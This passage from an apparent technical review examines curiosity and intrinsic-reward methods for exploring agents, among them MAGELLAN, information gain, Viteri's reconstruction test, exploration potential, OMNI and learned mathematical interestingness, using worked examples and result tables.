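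Here are invented values for the robot:

| Goal | Estimated value | True value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a mastered door | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Touch the ceiling, which is out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the latch | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Make an omelette, which it overrates | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| Set a switch pattern, if it must learn each one separately | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
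| Set a new pattern, once it knows every switch | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The door and the ceiling score zero, so the robot has no reason to repeat what it has mastered or to attempt the impossible. If it tried to inflate its score by treating everything as rewarding, its estimates would rise to match and the score would fall to zero.

The omelette example is more worrying. The robot avoids the goal because it expects to be disappointed, even though overconfidence is a good reason to practise. Gershman sees the same tendency in people, citing evidence that those at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. This may describe people correctly, but an agent preparing for an unknown task needs to find out where it is overconfident.

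He also considers a mixed score, $V_g - (1-\alpha)\hat V_g$, which gives weight α to value itself. With α at 0.5, the omelette scores 0.10 instead of −0.30. But the mastered door now scores 0.475, almost as much as the latch's 0.50, so the robot has less reason to leave the door.

The robot can't look up the column of true values. If it could, it would correct its estimates and every score would be zero. It can expect a positive error only if it knows that its estimates lag behind its skill or started too low. Gershman notes that the agent must anticipate which goals will bring positive errors, and says he hasn't yet turned the idea into a practical algorithm. The paper contains no experiments.

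Expected prediction error doesn't keep the robot away from pointless goals either. If the robot must learn each pattern separately, each of the million patterns on the panel can score well. None of the five criteria is about usefulness, and the first favours the patterns because they make up nearly all the goals in the house. But Gershman is partly trying to explain human behaviour, and people do pursue pointless goals, as the man with the pub record did.

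### Predicting success on untried goals

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts its own success. The agent, a language model with 248 million parameters, acts in a text world called Little-Zoo. Its goals range from picking up an object to growing a carnivore, which requires water to grow a plant, the plant to grow a herbivore, and the herbivore to feed the carnivore. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, about 20,000 were impossible because something was missing from the scene, and only about 25 involved carnivores.

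A second copy of the language model takes a goal as input and estimates the probability that the agent will achieve it. The agent trains this estimator on its recent successes and failures, and keeps old versions of it. The absolute difference between an old estimate and the current one gives the agent's absolute competence progress on any goal, without testing the agent again. The agent chooses some goals at random and the rest with probability proportional to this difference. Because the estimator represents similar goals in similar ways, success at growing one plant can raise its estimate for others that the agent hasn't tried.

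Gaven and colleagues trained agents for 500,000 episodes, an average of 20 per goal, and repeated each experiment eight times. Agents using MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% on every kind of achievable goal. Agents that chose goals uniformly or tracked progress on each goal separately did not. On goals the agents had never practised, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was wrong by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for separate tracking. It was least accurate on goals involving carnivores, with an error of 0.30.

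Another method did slightly better, with an error of 0.09, and learned faster. But experts had sorted its goals into groups, with all the impossible ones in a separate group. It could therefore sample that group a few times and move on, while MAGELLAN kept running into impossible goals whenever it explored at random.

MAGELLAN predicts progress better across goals than across time. Gaven and colleagues define progress as the improvement that further practice would bring, but they can't compute this, so they use past improvement instead. They rank goals by the size of the change, although in Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory the size of past drops matters far less than how recent they are.

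This kind of estimator would help with the panel in the robot's house. If practising a few hundred patterns made the robot good at the rest, the estimator would predict more success on untried patterns too, and would soon predict no further progress on the panel. But it would still count all goals equally, as Gaven and colleagues do when they define overall success as an average over every goal.

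Developers of language models face a similar choice when they pick training questions. In one common method, the model answers each question several times and learns from the differences between good and bad answers, so it learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong. *ThinkPrior* (2026) uses another model to estimate, before the first model tries a question, how likely that question is to produce both good and bad answers. This more than halved the number of wasted questions early in training. In one setup, it reduced the number of generated answers by 10.6% without lowering average accuracy on a mathematics test.

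Labels that mark questions as learnable or unlearnable can be unreliable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that questions labelled unlearnable did improve with training, at roughly a third of the rate of learnable ones. Many of the labels also changed when the same model took the test again with no training in between.

Forecasting can also help an agent that rewrites its own program. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) describes a system in which a language model predicts how a proposed change will affect each task. If the predicted score is below the current program's, the agent revises the change once before testing it. Over 40 rounds on coding tasks, the best agents improved by 13.25 percentage points on tasks they had not seen, compared with 5.42 for a system without forecasts. The predictor also learned from its mistakes, and in 19 of 28 comparisons its proposed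 update was more accurate than the version in use. But Xie and colleagues chose the tasks, so the agent only had to predict how to get better at them.

### Curiosity without retraining

Another way to reduce the computation needed to measure progress is to use a model that learns without retraining. A large sequence model can learn a pattern from examples in its input without changing its parameters, which is called in-context learning. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) used such a model in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* to reward an explorer for gathering useful observations. They trained the explorer in many sample worlds so that it could choose informative actions from the start in a new one.

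They wanted the reward to equal information gain, which is how much an observation is expected to reveal about the unknown rules θ of the current world. One of their rewards compares the model's predictions with and without the observation $s_t$ in its input:

$$r_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T}\left[\log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t'}) - \log \rho(s_{t'} \mid h_{t' \setminus t})\right]$$

Here ρ is the model's predicted probability, $h_{t'}$ is the history before step t′, and $h_{t'\setminus t}$ is the same history with $s_t$ hidden. Suppose the robot turns the left knob for the first time, and the knob is equally likely to control either of two burners. When the robot turns the knob again, the first observation raises the predicted probability of the correct burner from 0.5 to 1, a gain of one bit. Later turns add nothing to this gain, because the second turn would have revealed the correct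 burner anyway.

Elmoznino and colleagues proved that no reward based on a finite number of such predictions equals information gain on average in every world. The thrown rice shows why this reward can fail. The robot learns nothing about the rules from where the grains land, but the grains stay there, so seeing them makes the next image much easier to predict. The robot therefore earns a large reward for throwing the rice.

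This problem disappears when each result depends only on the current action and the fixed rules, as in a series of separate experiments. The average reward is then never more than the information gain, and approaches it as the series gets longer. A second reward, from Schmidhuber's earlier work, is based on how much better the model would predict the same result if the experiment were repeated. On average, this reward is never less than the information gain.

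They tested both rewards in three settings of this kind. In the first, the agent had to learn an unknown function from measurements that were noisy in some squares of a checkerboard. The second was the code-breaking game *Mastermind*, and the third was a game in which the agent discovers how six potions change 108 kinds of stone. In the two games, a reward for surprise worked about as well as these two rewards until the researchers added noise. With noise, it did worse than choosing at random in all three settings, while the other two still worked well. On the checkerboard, those two did as well as training directly on how accurately the agent could reconstruct the function.

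Somebody has to supply the model with suitable sample worlds to learn from. The model also learns from random behaviour, so its predictions may get worse once a curious explorer starts to produce unusual data. Information gain also counts every bit about the rules equally. Learning which of two burners a knob controls would count for one bit, and so would learning which of two lights a switch controls, even if the robot's owner only wanted it to cook dinner.

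## Do intrinsic rewards gather the evidence that later goals need?

Information gain measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs about which world it is in. Suppose the agent gives each possible world Q a probability q(Q) before the observation and p(Q) after it. The gain in bits is

$$\sum_Q p(Q)\,\log_2\frac{p(Q)}{q(Q)}$$

which mathematicians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the stove's left knob is equally likely to control any of four burners, turning it raises the probability of the correct burner from 1/4 to 1, a gain of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A new frame of static gains nothing, because every possible world gives that frame the same probability and the agent's beliefs don't change.

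### Agents that seek knowledge

In 2011 Laurent Orseau developed an agent that sought observations it couldn't predict. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, this is the same as seeking information when nothing in the world is random. Only one observation can then come next in each possible world, so the agent can be unsure what it will see only if it is unsure which world it is in. But random noise is unpredictable even when it carries no information. In an interview with MIRI, a research institute, Orseau said the agent might stare at a detuned television forever (*Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, 2013).

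In *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) fixed this by making expected information gain the agent's only aim. They proved that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never leave. It also learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. An ordinary reward-seeking agent generally can't do this, since it may learn only what its own behaviour leads to.

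Their main example considers every world that a computer program could simulate, which is far too many for a real machine. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proved that an algorithm can find a nearly optimal action for an agent that considers all of these worlds by repeatedly revising its guess. The guess eventually stops changing, but in general nobody can tell when it has.

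The prediction guarantee also covers only the actions still available to the agent. If an early action destroyed the only chance to learn something, the agent can predict the results of everything it could still do and yet know less than it might have.

### Reconstructing what another explorer would have seen

Viteri and colleagues propose a test that takes such lost chances into account. When two policies start from the same point in the same unknown world, one explores at least as well as the other if its history can be converted into the history the other would have produced. The conversion may use random numbers, but it has to work without knowing which world is real.

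Let E be the history an agent has collected and T the history that another policy would have produced. The error in reconstructing T from E is

$$\delta(E,T) = \inf_G\,\sup_Q\; d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(G E(Q),\,T(Q)\big)$$

Here G is the conversion procedure, and E(Q) and T(Q) are probability distributions over the possible histories in world Q. The distance $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. The formula gives the best procedure's error in the world where that procedure does worst. A policy passes the test against another if, for every finite stretch of the other's history, this error approaches zero as the policy collects more data.

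The error limits how much worse a later decision can be. Suppose someone must choose among several options, with a payoff between 0 and 1 that depends on the world. Using the reconstruction instead of the real history lowers their best expected payoff by at most δ, whatever the payoffs are. An agent that passes the test against every policy therefore has the evidence to make any such decision about as well as if it had explored in any other way.

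### The alarm and the display

Viteri and colleagues use the test on a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first action puts the machine permanently into one of two modes. In inspection mode, the machine reports at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, it gives no report, but its display keeps showing digits and colours. The agent controls the digit with its buttons, and a fair coin toss determines the colour. The agent knows this rule from the start, so it has nothing to learn from the display. In both modes, the agent can check on every second step whether the alarm is ringing.

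An agent that has inspected can reconstruct what it would have seen in play mode. It copies its record of the alarm, works out which buttons the other policy would have pressed, and tosses a coin for each colour.

The reverse is impossible. Suppose the agent has played for 1,000 steps and the alarm hasn't rung. It would have seen the same things whether the alarm was going to ring at step 2,000 or never, but the inspection report would be different. Any guess at the report must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of these two cases. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the alarm could always ring later. If the agent inspects with probability s, its error in reconstructing the report is exactly (1−s)/2.

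So inspecting is strictly better exploration, and we can check which rewards lead an agent to do it. For rewards that depend on beliefs, the agent starts out giving probability 1/2 to an alarm that never rings, 1/4 to one that rings at the first check, 1/8 to the second, and so on. The formulas in the paper then give these totals:

| Reward | Period or discount | Inspect | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
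| Count bonus | 10,000 steps | At most 202 | At least 278 |
| Surprise, in bits | γ = 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| Empowerment after the first action, in bits | γ = 0.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Information gain, in bits | γ = 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Information gain, in bits | No discount | 2 | 2 |

The count bonus here depends on how often the agent has seen each of four possible observations. After inspecting, the agent sees the same blank observation almost every time, so the bonus shrinks quickly. The display's observations are more evenly spread. Viteri and colleagues proved that if the agent adds up its bonuses over at least 64 steps, every policy with the highest total skips inspection. With no time limit, every policy's total is infinite, so the bonus doesn't favor either mode.

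Rewarding surprise favours play, the mode with the display on, for every discount factor between 0 and 1. The first observation is equally surprising on average in both modes. After that, each colour adds one bit of surprise because a coin toss decides it, while a dark display adds none. Empowerment is the influence of the agent's actions on what it later observes. Rewarding it also favours play, for every such discount factor and for the long-run average, because the buttons change the digit only while the display is on.

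A reward for information gain leads the agent to inspect because the report provides one bit immediately. If the agent plays instead, it has to gather the same information by watching the alarm. Both choices have an expected total gain of two bits, so the reward favours inspection only if later gains are discounted.

This tie is less worrying than the other failures. After ten silent checks, the playing agent is 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. If its prior is reasonable, it has lost very little. It fails the test because the test requires a reliable answer in every world, including those where the alarm rings very late.

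The test also measures only the evidence an agent gathers. The agent that inspected can describe a colourful display but can no longer produce one, so the agent that chose to play would be better prepared if a later owner wanted the display itself.

### Skills and compression

Skill discovery can fail the same test. In another small world, one starting action reveals an unknown bit and two others lead to labelled dead ends. Under DIAYN, an agent with two skills gets the most reward when each final state shows which skill produced it. An agent that maximizes this reward can't use the revealing action in both skills, because they would then sometimes end in the same state. If it picks its skills with equal probability, it reveals the bit in at most half of its runs.

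Compression progress has a different problem. Suppose one button reports an unknown fact about the world, as a 0 or a 1, and the other reports a coin toss. The first answer the agent gets then repeats forever. A compressor that isn't given information about which button is which can't distinguish their records, so swapping what the buttons report doesn't change the average reward for pressing either one. Viteri and colleagues proved that in at least one of the two arrangements, some policy achieves the highest possible compression progress but gathers no information about the world. The proof doesn't cover a compressor that is given information about which button is which.

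### Learning three bits instead of four

An agent could also earn a reward for any change in its beliefs, in either direction. Orseau and colleagues defined two such rewards. Absolute movement is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the worlds. Hellinger movement is the sum of the squared changes in the square roots of those probabilities. In the alarm environment, agents that maximise either reward inspect, with or without a discount.

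Viteri and colleagues then built a world with four unknown bits, giving sixteen equally likely possibilities. The agent can reveal all four bits with its first action, or it can reveal three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. They also tested Brier gain, which adds up the squared changes in the probabilities.

| Reward, without a discount | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
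|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Brier gain | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute movement | 1.88 | 3 |
| Hellinger movement | 1.50 | 1.76 |

When the agent learns everything at once, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen together lose the same amount, so the total absolute change is 15/16 + 15/16, or 1.88. When it learns one bit, half of the worlds drop out. They lose 1/2 in total and the remaining worlds gain 1/2, so each bit earns 1. One update can never earn more than 2, however much the agent learns from it, so several small updates can earn more than one large one. The agent still chooses three bits if it discounts with γ of 0.9 or more.

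Information gain avoids this because, on average, it equals the reduction in the agent's uncertainty. An agent that goes from four bits of uncertainty to none receives a total reward of four bits, whether it gets there in one step or several.

### When information gain is enough

Viteri and colleagues proved that strictly better exploration always earns more total information gain, and more total Brier gain, if the possible worlds, actions and observations are finite in number and the agent starts by giving every possible world a nonzero probability. Under these conditions, if some policy passes the test against all others, the policies with the highest total of either gain are exactly those that pass.

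The proof depends on the probability of the least likely world. Suppose the agent gives that world a probability of 0.01. If a reconstruction is wrong by 0.001 on average over all the worlds, its error in any single world is at most 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. So as the average error approaches zero, the worst error does too. But the alarm has infinitely many possible delays, some with arbitrarily small probabilities, so the average error can be tiny even when the error in a very unlikely world is large.

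The guarantee also requires an undiscounted total. Suppose a robot can read one line of a manual now or wait ten steps for a page with that line and three more, but can't do both. If each line is worth one bit and γ is 0.8, the page's discounted value is 4 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.43 bits, so the robot reads the single line. Discounting hurts here, though it helps in the alarm environment, where the better evidence comes first.

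### A score that needs weights

Viteri and colleagues also constructed a score that always rises when exploration strictly improves, even with infinitely many possible worlds. It starts from an infinite list of experiments that an agent could have done from the starting point. The list is detailed enough to come arbitrarily close to any finite experiment. If $\ell_j(\pi)$ is the error that remains when the agent tries to reconstruct experiment j from policy π's history, with as much time as it likes, the score is

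$$J_w(\pi) = 1 - \sum_j w_j\,\ell_j(\pi)$$

The weights $w_j$ are positive and add up to 1. If some policy can reconstruct every experiment, any such weights will work, because that policy scores 1 and every policy that cannot reconstruct them all scores less.

The weights matter when no policy can learn everything. Suppose there are two unknown bits, and the agent's first action reveals one bit of its choice, after which all observations are blank. If it chooses bit 1 with probability s, its error is (1−s)/2 for bit 1 and s/2 for bit 2. Reducing one error increases the other, so without weights, no choice of s explores better than any other.

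The household robot would face this choice if the fridge held a single egg, which it could boil or fry. Ignoring the other experiments, suppose the designer gives learning about boiling a weight of 0.6 and learning about frying a weight of 0.4. The weighted error is then 0.3 − 0.1s, where s is the probability of boiling, so the robot minimizes it by always boiling the egg. If the weights were reversed, the robot should always fry the egg. The list of experiments also includes flipping switches, and when the robot doesn't have time for everything, whether it should use the panel or the stove depends on the designer's weights.

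No algorithm can calculate such a score for every policy. A policy could run a computer program in the background and read an unknown bit only if the program stops. Its score would then show whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs.

In a planning study, Viteri and colleagues tested simpler versions of the score on 22 families of four or eight possible worlds. They computed the best three-step policy for each objective and tested it against all 32,768 possible four-step plans. In 18 families, the policy that minimised average reconstruction error had a smaller worst-case error than the policy that maximised Brier gain. The two policies tied in two families, and the Brier policy did better in the other two.

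The advantage depended on how they measured it. They also checked how often each objective's policy could reconstruct six fixed experiments with errors of at most 0.02:

| Objective | Families passed with four steps | Families passed with five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest average error | 4 of 22 | 14 of 22 |
| Smallest worst error | 4 of 22 | 16 of 22 |
| Brier gain | 6 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Information gain | 5 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
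| Count bonus | 3 of 22 | 5 of 22 |
| Random actions | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 |

In an earlier benchmark with ten families and a different measure, another version of the score lost to Brier gain five times and never beat it. The researchers designed the comparisons in the main study after looking at the cases, and they don't claim their objectives are better in general.

These results all concern policies that maximise their objective exactly, in small worlds where the agent starts with a complete list of possibilities. A real agent might never find the best policy for its reward, or might come across useful evidence while it is still learning. The alarm environment shows that a count bonus can lead an agent away from the better evidence, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a house or a video game.

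### Counting only evidence that affects reward

An agent that values every bit of information equally can waste tries even where information gain works perfectly. *Exploration Potential* (Leike, 2016) gives an example with three slot machines whose average payouts are 0.6, 0.5 and −1. A few tries are enough to show that the third is the worst. But each further try reveals as much about its exact average as a try on either of the others would, so an agent rewarded for information about all three keeps going back to it.

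Leike proposes measuring only the uncertainty that bears on good behaviour. Exploration potential is

$$\mathrm{EP}(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\,\left|V_\nu^{\pi^*_\nu}(h) - \hat V^{\pi^*_\nu}(h)\right|$$

where w(ν|h) is the probability the agent gives to world ν after history h, and $\pi^*_\nu$ is the best policy for that world. The formula compares the true value of this policy in world ν with the agent's current estimate of its value. Exploration potential falls to zero when the agent can correctly value the best policy for every world it still considers possible.

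Suppose the robot knows its usual way of holding a knife is worth 0.5. A new grip is equally likely to be worth 0.9 or 0.1, so the robot estimates it at 0.5. If the new grip is good, the best policy is to use it, and the robot's estimate is wrong by 0.4. If the new grip is bad, the best policy is to keep the usual one, which the robot values correctly. Exploration potential is therefore 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and one informative try would bring it to zero. Finding out whether switch 3 controls a hidden light might also yield one bit of information, but it wouldn't reduce exploration potential if no reward depended on the light.

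Leike proved that an agent learns to act optimally in the long run if its exploration potential goes to zero and it gradually shifts from exploring to using what it knows. The converse also holds if each possible world has one best policy that clearly beats the rest. Both results assume that the agent learns to predict the value of the policy it is following.

In a simulation with four slot machines, an agent that always tried to reduce its exploration potential had lost less reward after 10,000 steps than a standard method called UCB1, but more than Thompson sampling. Leike notes that the agent's strategy is generally poor at collecting reward in more complicated worlds.

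Each possible world in the formula has its own rewards, so the household robot could use exploration potential during its week alone only if someone gave it a prior over rewards.

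## Can human judgement tell an agent what is interesting?

Somebody has to supply the weights or reward prior for the scores that steer an agent away from pointless targets. A designer would struggle to write these for a whole house, but people have already written a great deal about what they find useful, new or dull. A language model trained on this writing might be able to rank tasks the way a person would.

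In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built a system around this idea. The name stands for "open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness", where open-endedness means continuing to learn new things indefinitely. They wanted to solve the problem of learnable trivia, in which an agent that follows learning progress could rearrange silverware forever, much as the household robot could keep setting new switch patterns. They argue that hand-written formulas for interestingness have consistently ended up rewarding something trivial, whereas people can usually recognise an interesting task even if they can't define one.

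### Two filters

OMNI picks the agent's next training task as follows:

1. Test the agent regularly on every task. Keep a running average of its success rate, and a second average that follows the first more slowly.
2. Adjust both averages so that changes count for more when success is rare, and use the absolute difference between them as the measure of learning progress. Give tasks with more progress a higher weight.
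3. Show a language model a description of the world, the tasks the agent already does well and the tasks that need judging. Ask which of them a person would find interesting to learn next.
4. Multiply the weight of every boring task by 0.001, then draw a task at random according to the weights.

Zhang and colleagues first tested OMNI in *Crafter*, a two-dimensional game of gathering materials and making tools. They chose 15 tasks as interesting. To these they added 90 boring tasks, which were repeats such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. In the second world, BabyAI, an agent moves around small rooms and follows up to five instructions in a row, such as opening a door and then picking up a ball. The third was a realistic simulated kitchen. The table gives the median number of tasks learned in ten runs:

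| How the agent chose tasks | *Crafter*, interesting or boring (of 105) | *Crafter*, interesting only (of 15) | BabyAI (of 1,364) | Kitchen (no fixed list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

A task counted as learned once the agent reached a success rate of about 20% in the first two worlds and 60% in the kitchen. In *Crafter*, the agent using OMNI even learned more of the boring tasks than the agent following progress alone, though it rarely practised them. Practising the distinct skills probably helped it with the boring tasks too.

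The language models were GPT-3 in *Crafter* and GPT-4 in the other two worlds, both far weaker than current ones. They still did almost as well as an "oracle" that sorted tasks by the researchers' own idea of what was interesting. But the sorting was easy, because a model could spot the boring tasks by noticing that they added little to the existing list. In *Crafter* they were repeats, and in two further tests they were combinations of other tasks or the same task in different words ("gather wood" for "collect wood"). None of the tests required the model to distinguish useful new skills from useless ones, as the household robot must.

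In the kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but couldn't yet pick up the apple. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The other two agents got random combinations of conditions as their tasks, and most were too difficult. OMNI's lead there is therefore at least as much evidence that GPT-4 can propose feasible tasks as that it can propose interesting ones.

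Having the model write the list also matters because a large number of boring tasks can outweigh the interesting ones even after the model cuts their weights. Suppose the robot lists all million switch patterns and a thousand dishes, and expects 18 times as much progress on a pattern as on a dish. Even after the model cuts the weight of every pattern by a factor of 1,000, the robot would spend 95% of its attempts at the panel. A model that wrote its own list of things to do in a house would be unlikely to include a million patterns.

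### Writing the worlds as well

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) goes further by letting language models write the simulated worlds. The system keeps an archive of tasks that its robots have learned or failed. A model reads a few similar tasks from the archive and proposes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. It then writes a program for the world, the reward and the test of success. In another query, a model compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive, and the system discards it if the model finds nothing interestingly new. Otherwise a simulated robot practises the new task, starting from the policy for the closest task already learned. If the robot fails, the model revises the task, for example by simplifying the world.

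In one run, robots learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the model rejected one as uninteresting. After separate robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross that too.

Faldor and colleagues also tested the system without its two appeals to interestingness. The tasks became less varied, and fewer of them counted as learnable, solved and interesting. The second result is weak evidence, because a system that asks a language model for interesting tasks should do well when a language model also judges which tasks are interesting. The experiments trained a separate robot for each task, so they don't show that training on the whole collection prepares a robot for a task outside it.

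Later systems have applied the idea to research. The AI Scientist uses a language model to judge its own research ideas, and two mathematical agents from 2026, MECA and Moonshine, rely on the verdicts of critic agents. Gangloff (2026), who mentions all three in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, objects that nobody had checked such verdicts against what mathematicians single out as interesting.

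### Interesting to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which could be designs, proofs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is novel if

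$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

which means that something even harder to predict always lies further ahead. It is learnable if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] \quad \text{whenever } t < t' < T$$

which means that seeing more of the series always helps with what comes later. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable.

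Suppose a cook publishes harder and harder recipes. After reading ten, a reader predicts the eleventh with an error of 0.2 and the thirtieth with an error of 0.9. After reading twenty, the reader's error on the thirtieth has fallen to 0.5. If later recipes are always harder to predict, and reading more of them always reduces the error, the cook is open-ended for that reader. A screen of static is not open-ended, because once a viewer has learned how the noise is distributed, later frames are no harder to predict than the next one. A screen that keeps jumping to unrelated channels is not open-ended either, because the old channels don't help the viewer predict the new ones.

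Observers can disagree about whether the same system is novel or learnable. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a series of aircraft designs is novel to a mouse, which can't learn from it, and both novel and learnable to an engineering student. An alien with vast knowledge of aircraft could understand the designs but might find nothing new in them. An observer's memory also matters, because someone reading ever more advanced articles about calculus will eventually forget what a derivative is and then find later articles harder instead of easier.

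The definition doesn't determine which artifacts are worth learning about, because that depends on the error ℓ, which the observer chooses. If the robot set switches in ever more intricate sequences, an observer trying to predict the switches might find it open-ended, but an owner trying to predict only what was for dinner would find nothing new. Hughes and colleagues give priority to human observers because they want artifacts that are valuable to people, so human judgement enters as a choice about what the system is for.

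### What teaches a person may not teach a machine

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. They argue that OMNI in effect selects what a person would want to learn next. A machine learns differently and knows different things, so it may make progress on something that would teach a person nothing. For example, a robot might need to learn how hard its gripper can squeeze, which people rarely write about. The two also argue that a language model has no special ability to predict what it will itself understand next, and that human writing may be a poor guide to unexplored fields.

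OMNI's first filter partly addresses this objection. It measures the agent's own progress, so a task that would teach a person but not the agent soon loses its weight. But OMNI still cuts a task's weight by a factor of 1,000 if it sounds dull to people, even when the agent would learn from it.

Faldor and colleagues suggest that a model's judgement could extend well beyond human data if the model is given a growing archive of the system's own discoveries, but they leave this for future research. Zhang and colleagues propose giving the model the agent's history of attempts. For example, an agent that handles delicate objects well but has never peeled an egg shows no measurable progress at peeling, although it may only need more tries. With that history, the model might recommend persisting, and preliminary tests of the idea were encouraging.

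How much the objection matters depends on the aim. Herrmann and Schmidhuber want a system that keeps improving by itself until it reaches general intelligence, and human taste could limit such a system. But a person will give the household robot its job, so what people value is evidence about that job, even if it is a poor guide to how a robot learns.

### Early programs that did mathematics

Both sides assume that human judgements of interest are consistent enough for a program to copy. Researchers can test this assumption in mathematics, where a result, its proof and the earlier results it depends on are all explicit, and where people leave records of which results they consider important.

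The early programs relied on human judgement more than they might seem to. Lenat's AM began with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and 242 rules of thumb. One rule rated a concept as dull if several attempts to find examples of it had turned up few. AM arrived at prime numbers and at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But the user could stop AM at any time and mark a concept as interesting by naming it, as Colton, Bundy and Walsh explain in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery*. Of the 43 rules for rating concepts, 33 based a concept's interest on the interest of something else, so a single hint could redirect much of the search. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed AM's eventual limit to its inability to discover powerful new rules for the fields it opened up.

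Colton's own program, HR, rated concepts by a weighted sum of measures such as novelty and simplicity. The user set the weights beforehand, and HR then ran without interruption. It identified 14 interesting number sequences that were missing from the standard encyclopedia. It also found that if the sum of a number's divisors is prime, then so is the number of divisors, a theorem with a short proof. For example, 16 has five divisors, which add up to 31, and both 5 and 31 are prime. Colton and colleagues note that a program has to judge at once how interesting a result is, although this may become clear only much later.

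### Evolving a measure of interest

*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) replaced hand-chosen weights with a search for a short program that scores how interesting each mathematical concept is. The agent builds a theory by combining definitions, stating conjectures and sending these to an automatic prover. For instance, it can start from "x times z equals y" and define "there is some z for which x times z equals y", which means that x divides y. It uses the program's scores to decide what to build on.

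To find good scoring programs, they had a language model repeatedly rewrite the best ones so far. They judged each program by how many entries from a fixed list the agent reached in a minute. The list for number theory held 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory textbook, and another held 67 entries about a finite field, a number system with only 27 elements. The table shows the average number reached:

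| Scoring program | Number theory, from zero and "add one" | Number theory, from basic arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Simplicity, the best hand-written measure | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Equal mix of five hand-written measures | 6.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Best of 64 that GPT-4o wrote without feedback | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolved | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
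| Evolved, with reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

A measure that works can be hard to write down, even for a model trained on a great deal of mathematics. On average, GPT-4o's programs did little better than random choices, and they tended to overrate early concepts that led to nothing further. The evolved programs led the agent from basic arithmetic to powers and prime numbers, though some rated equality so highly that the agent filled its theory with redundant statements.

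Singh and colleagues used the same form of search to find rewards for simulated animals, but they scored candidates by meals eaten rather than by textbook ideas found. Human judgement enters here through the list of textbook ideas. If a program led the agent to an excellent idea that wasn't on the list, the program would get no credit for that idea itself.

### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff studied the human judgements themselves, using Mathlib, a large library of theorems with computer-checked proofs. People single out theorems there in three ways. Contributors list the main results of the files they write, and these lists include 3,205 theorems. Curators link theorems from lists such as "100 theorems", a well-known selection of landmarks. Some theorems also have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. The three selections overlap very little.

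For each theorem x, Gangloff computed a profile φ(x) of features available as soon as someone has proved it. These include the size of the statement, the length of the proof, the height of the chain of earlier results beneath it, and how widely those results are spread across subfields. The model for a group c of people is

$$\Pr[c \text{ singles out } x] = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_c + \langle w_c,\,\varphi(x)\rangle)}}$$

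where the weights $w_c$ say how much the group cares about each feature and $b_c$ sets how often it singles out anything. Each feature is a percentile within the theorem's own subfield, so that a field with long proofs gets no advantage.

The score is how often the model ranks a theorem that the group singled out above one that it didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Gangloff also asked a language model, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters, to rate how significant working mathematicians would consider each theorem.

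| Basis for ranking | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Height of the chain of earlier results | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
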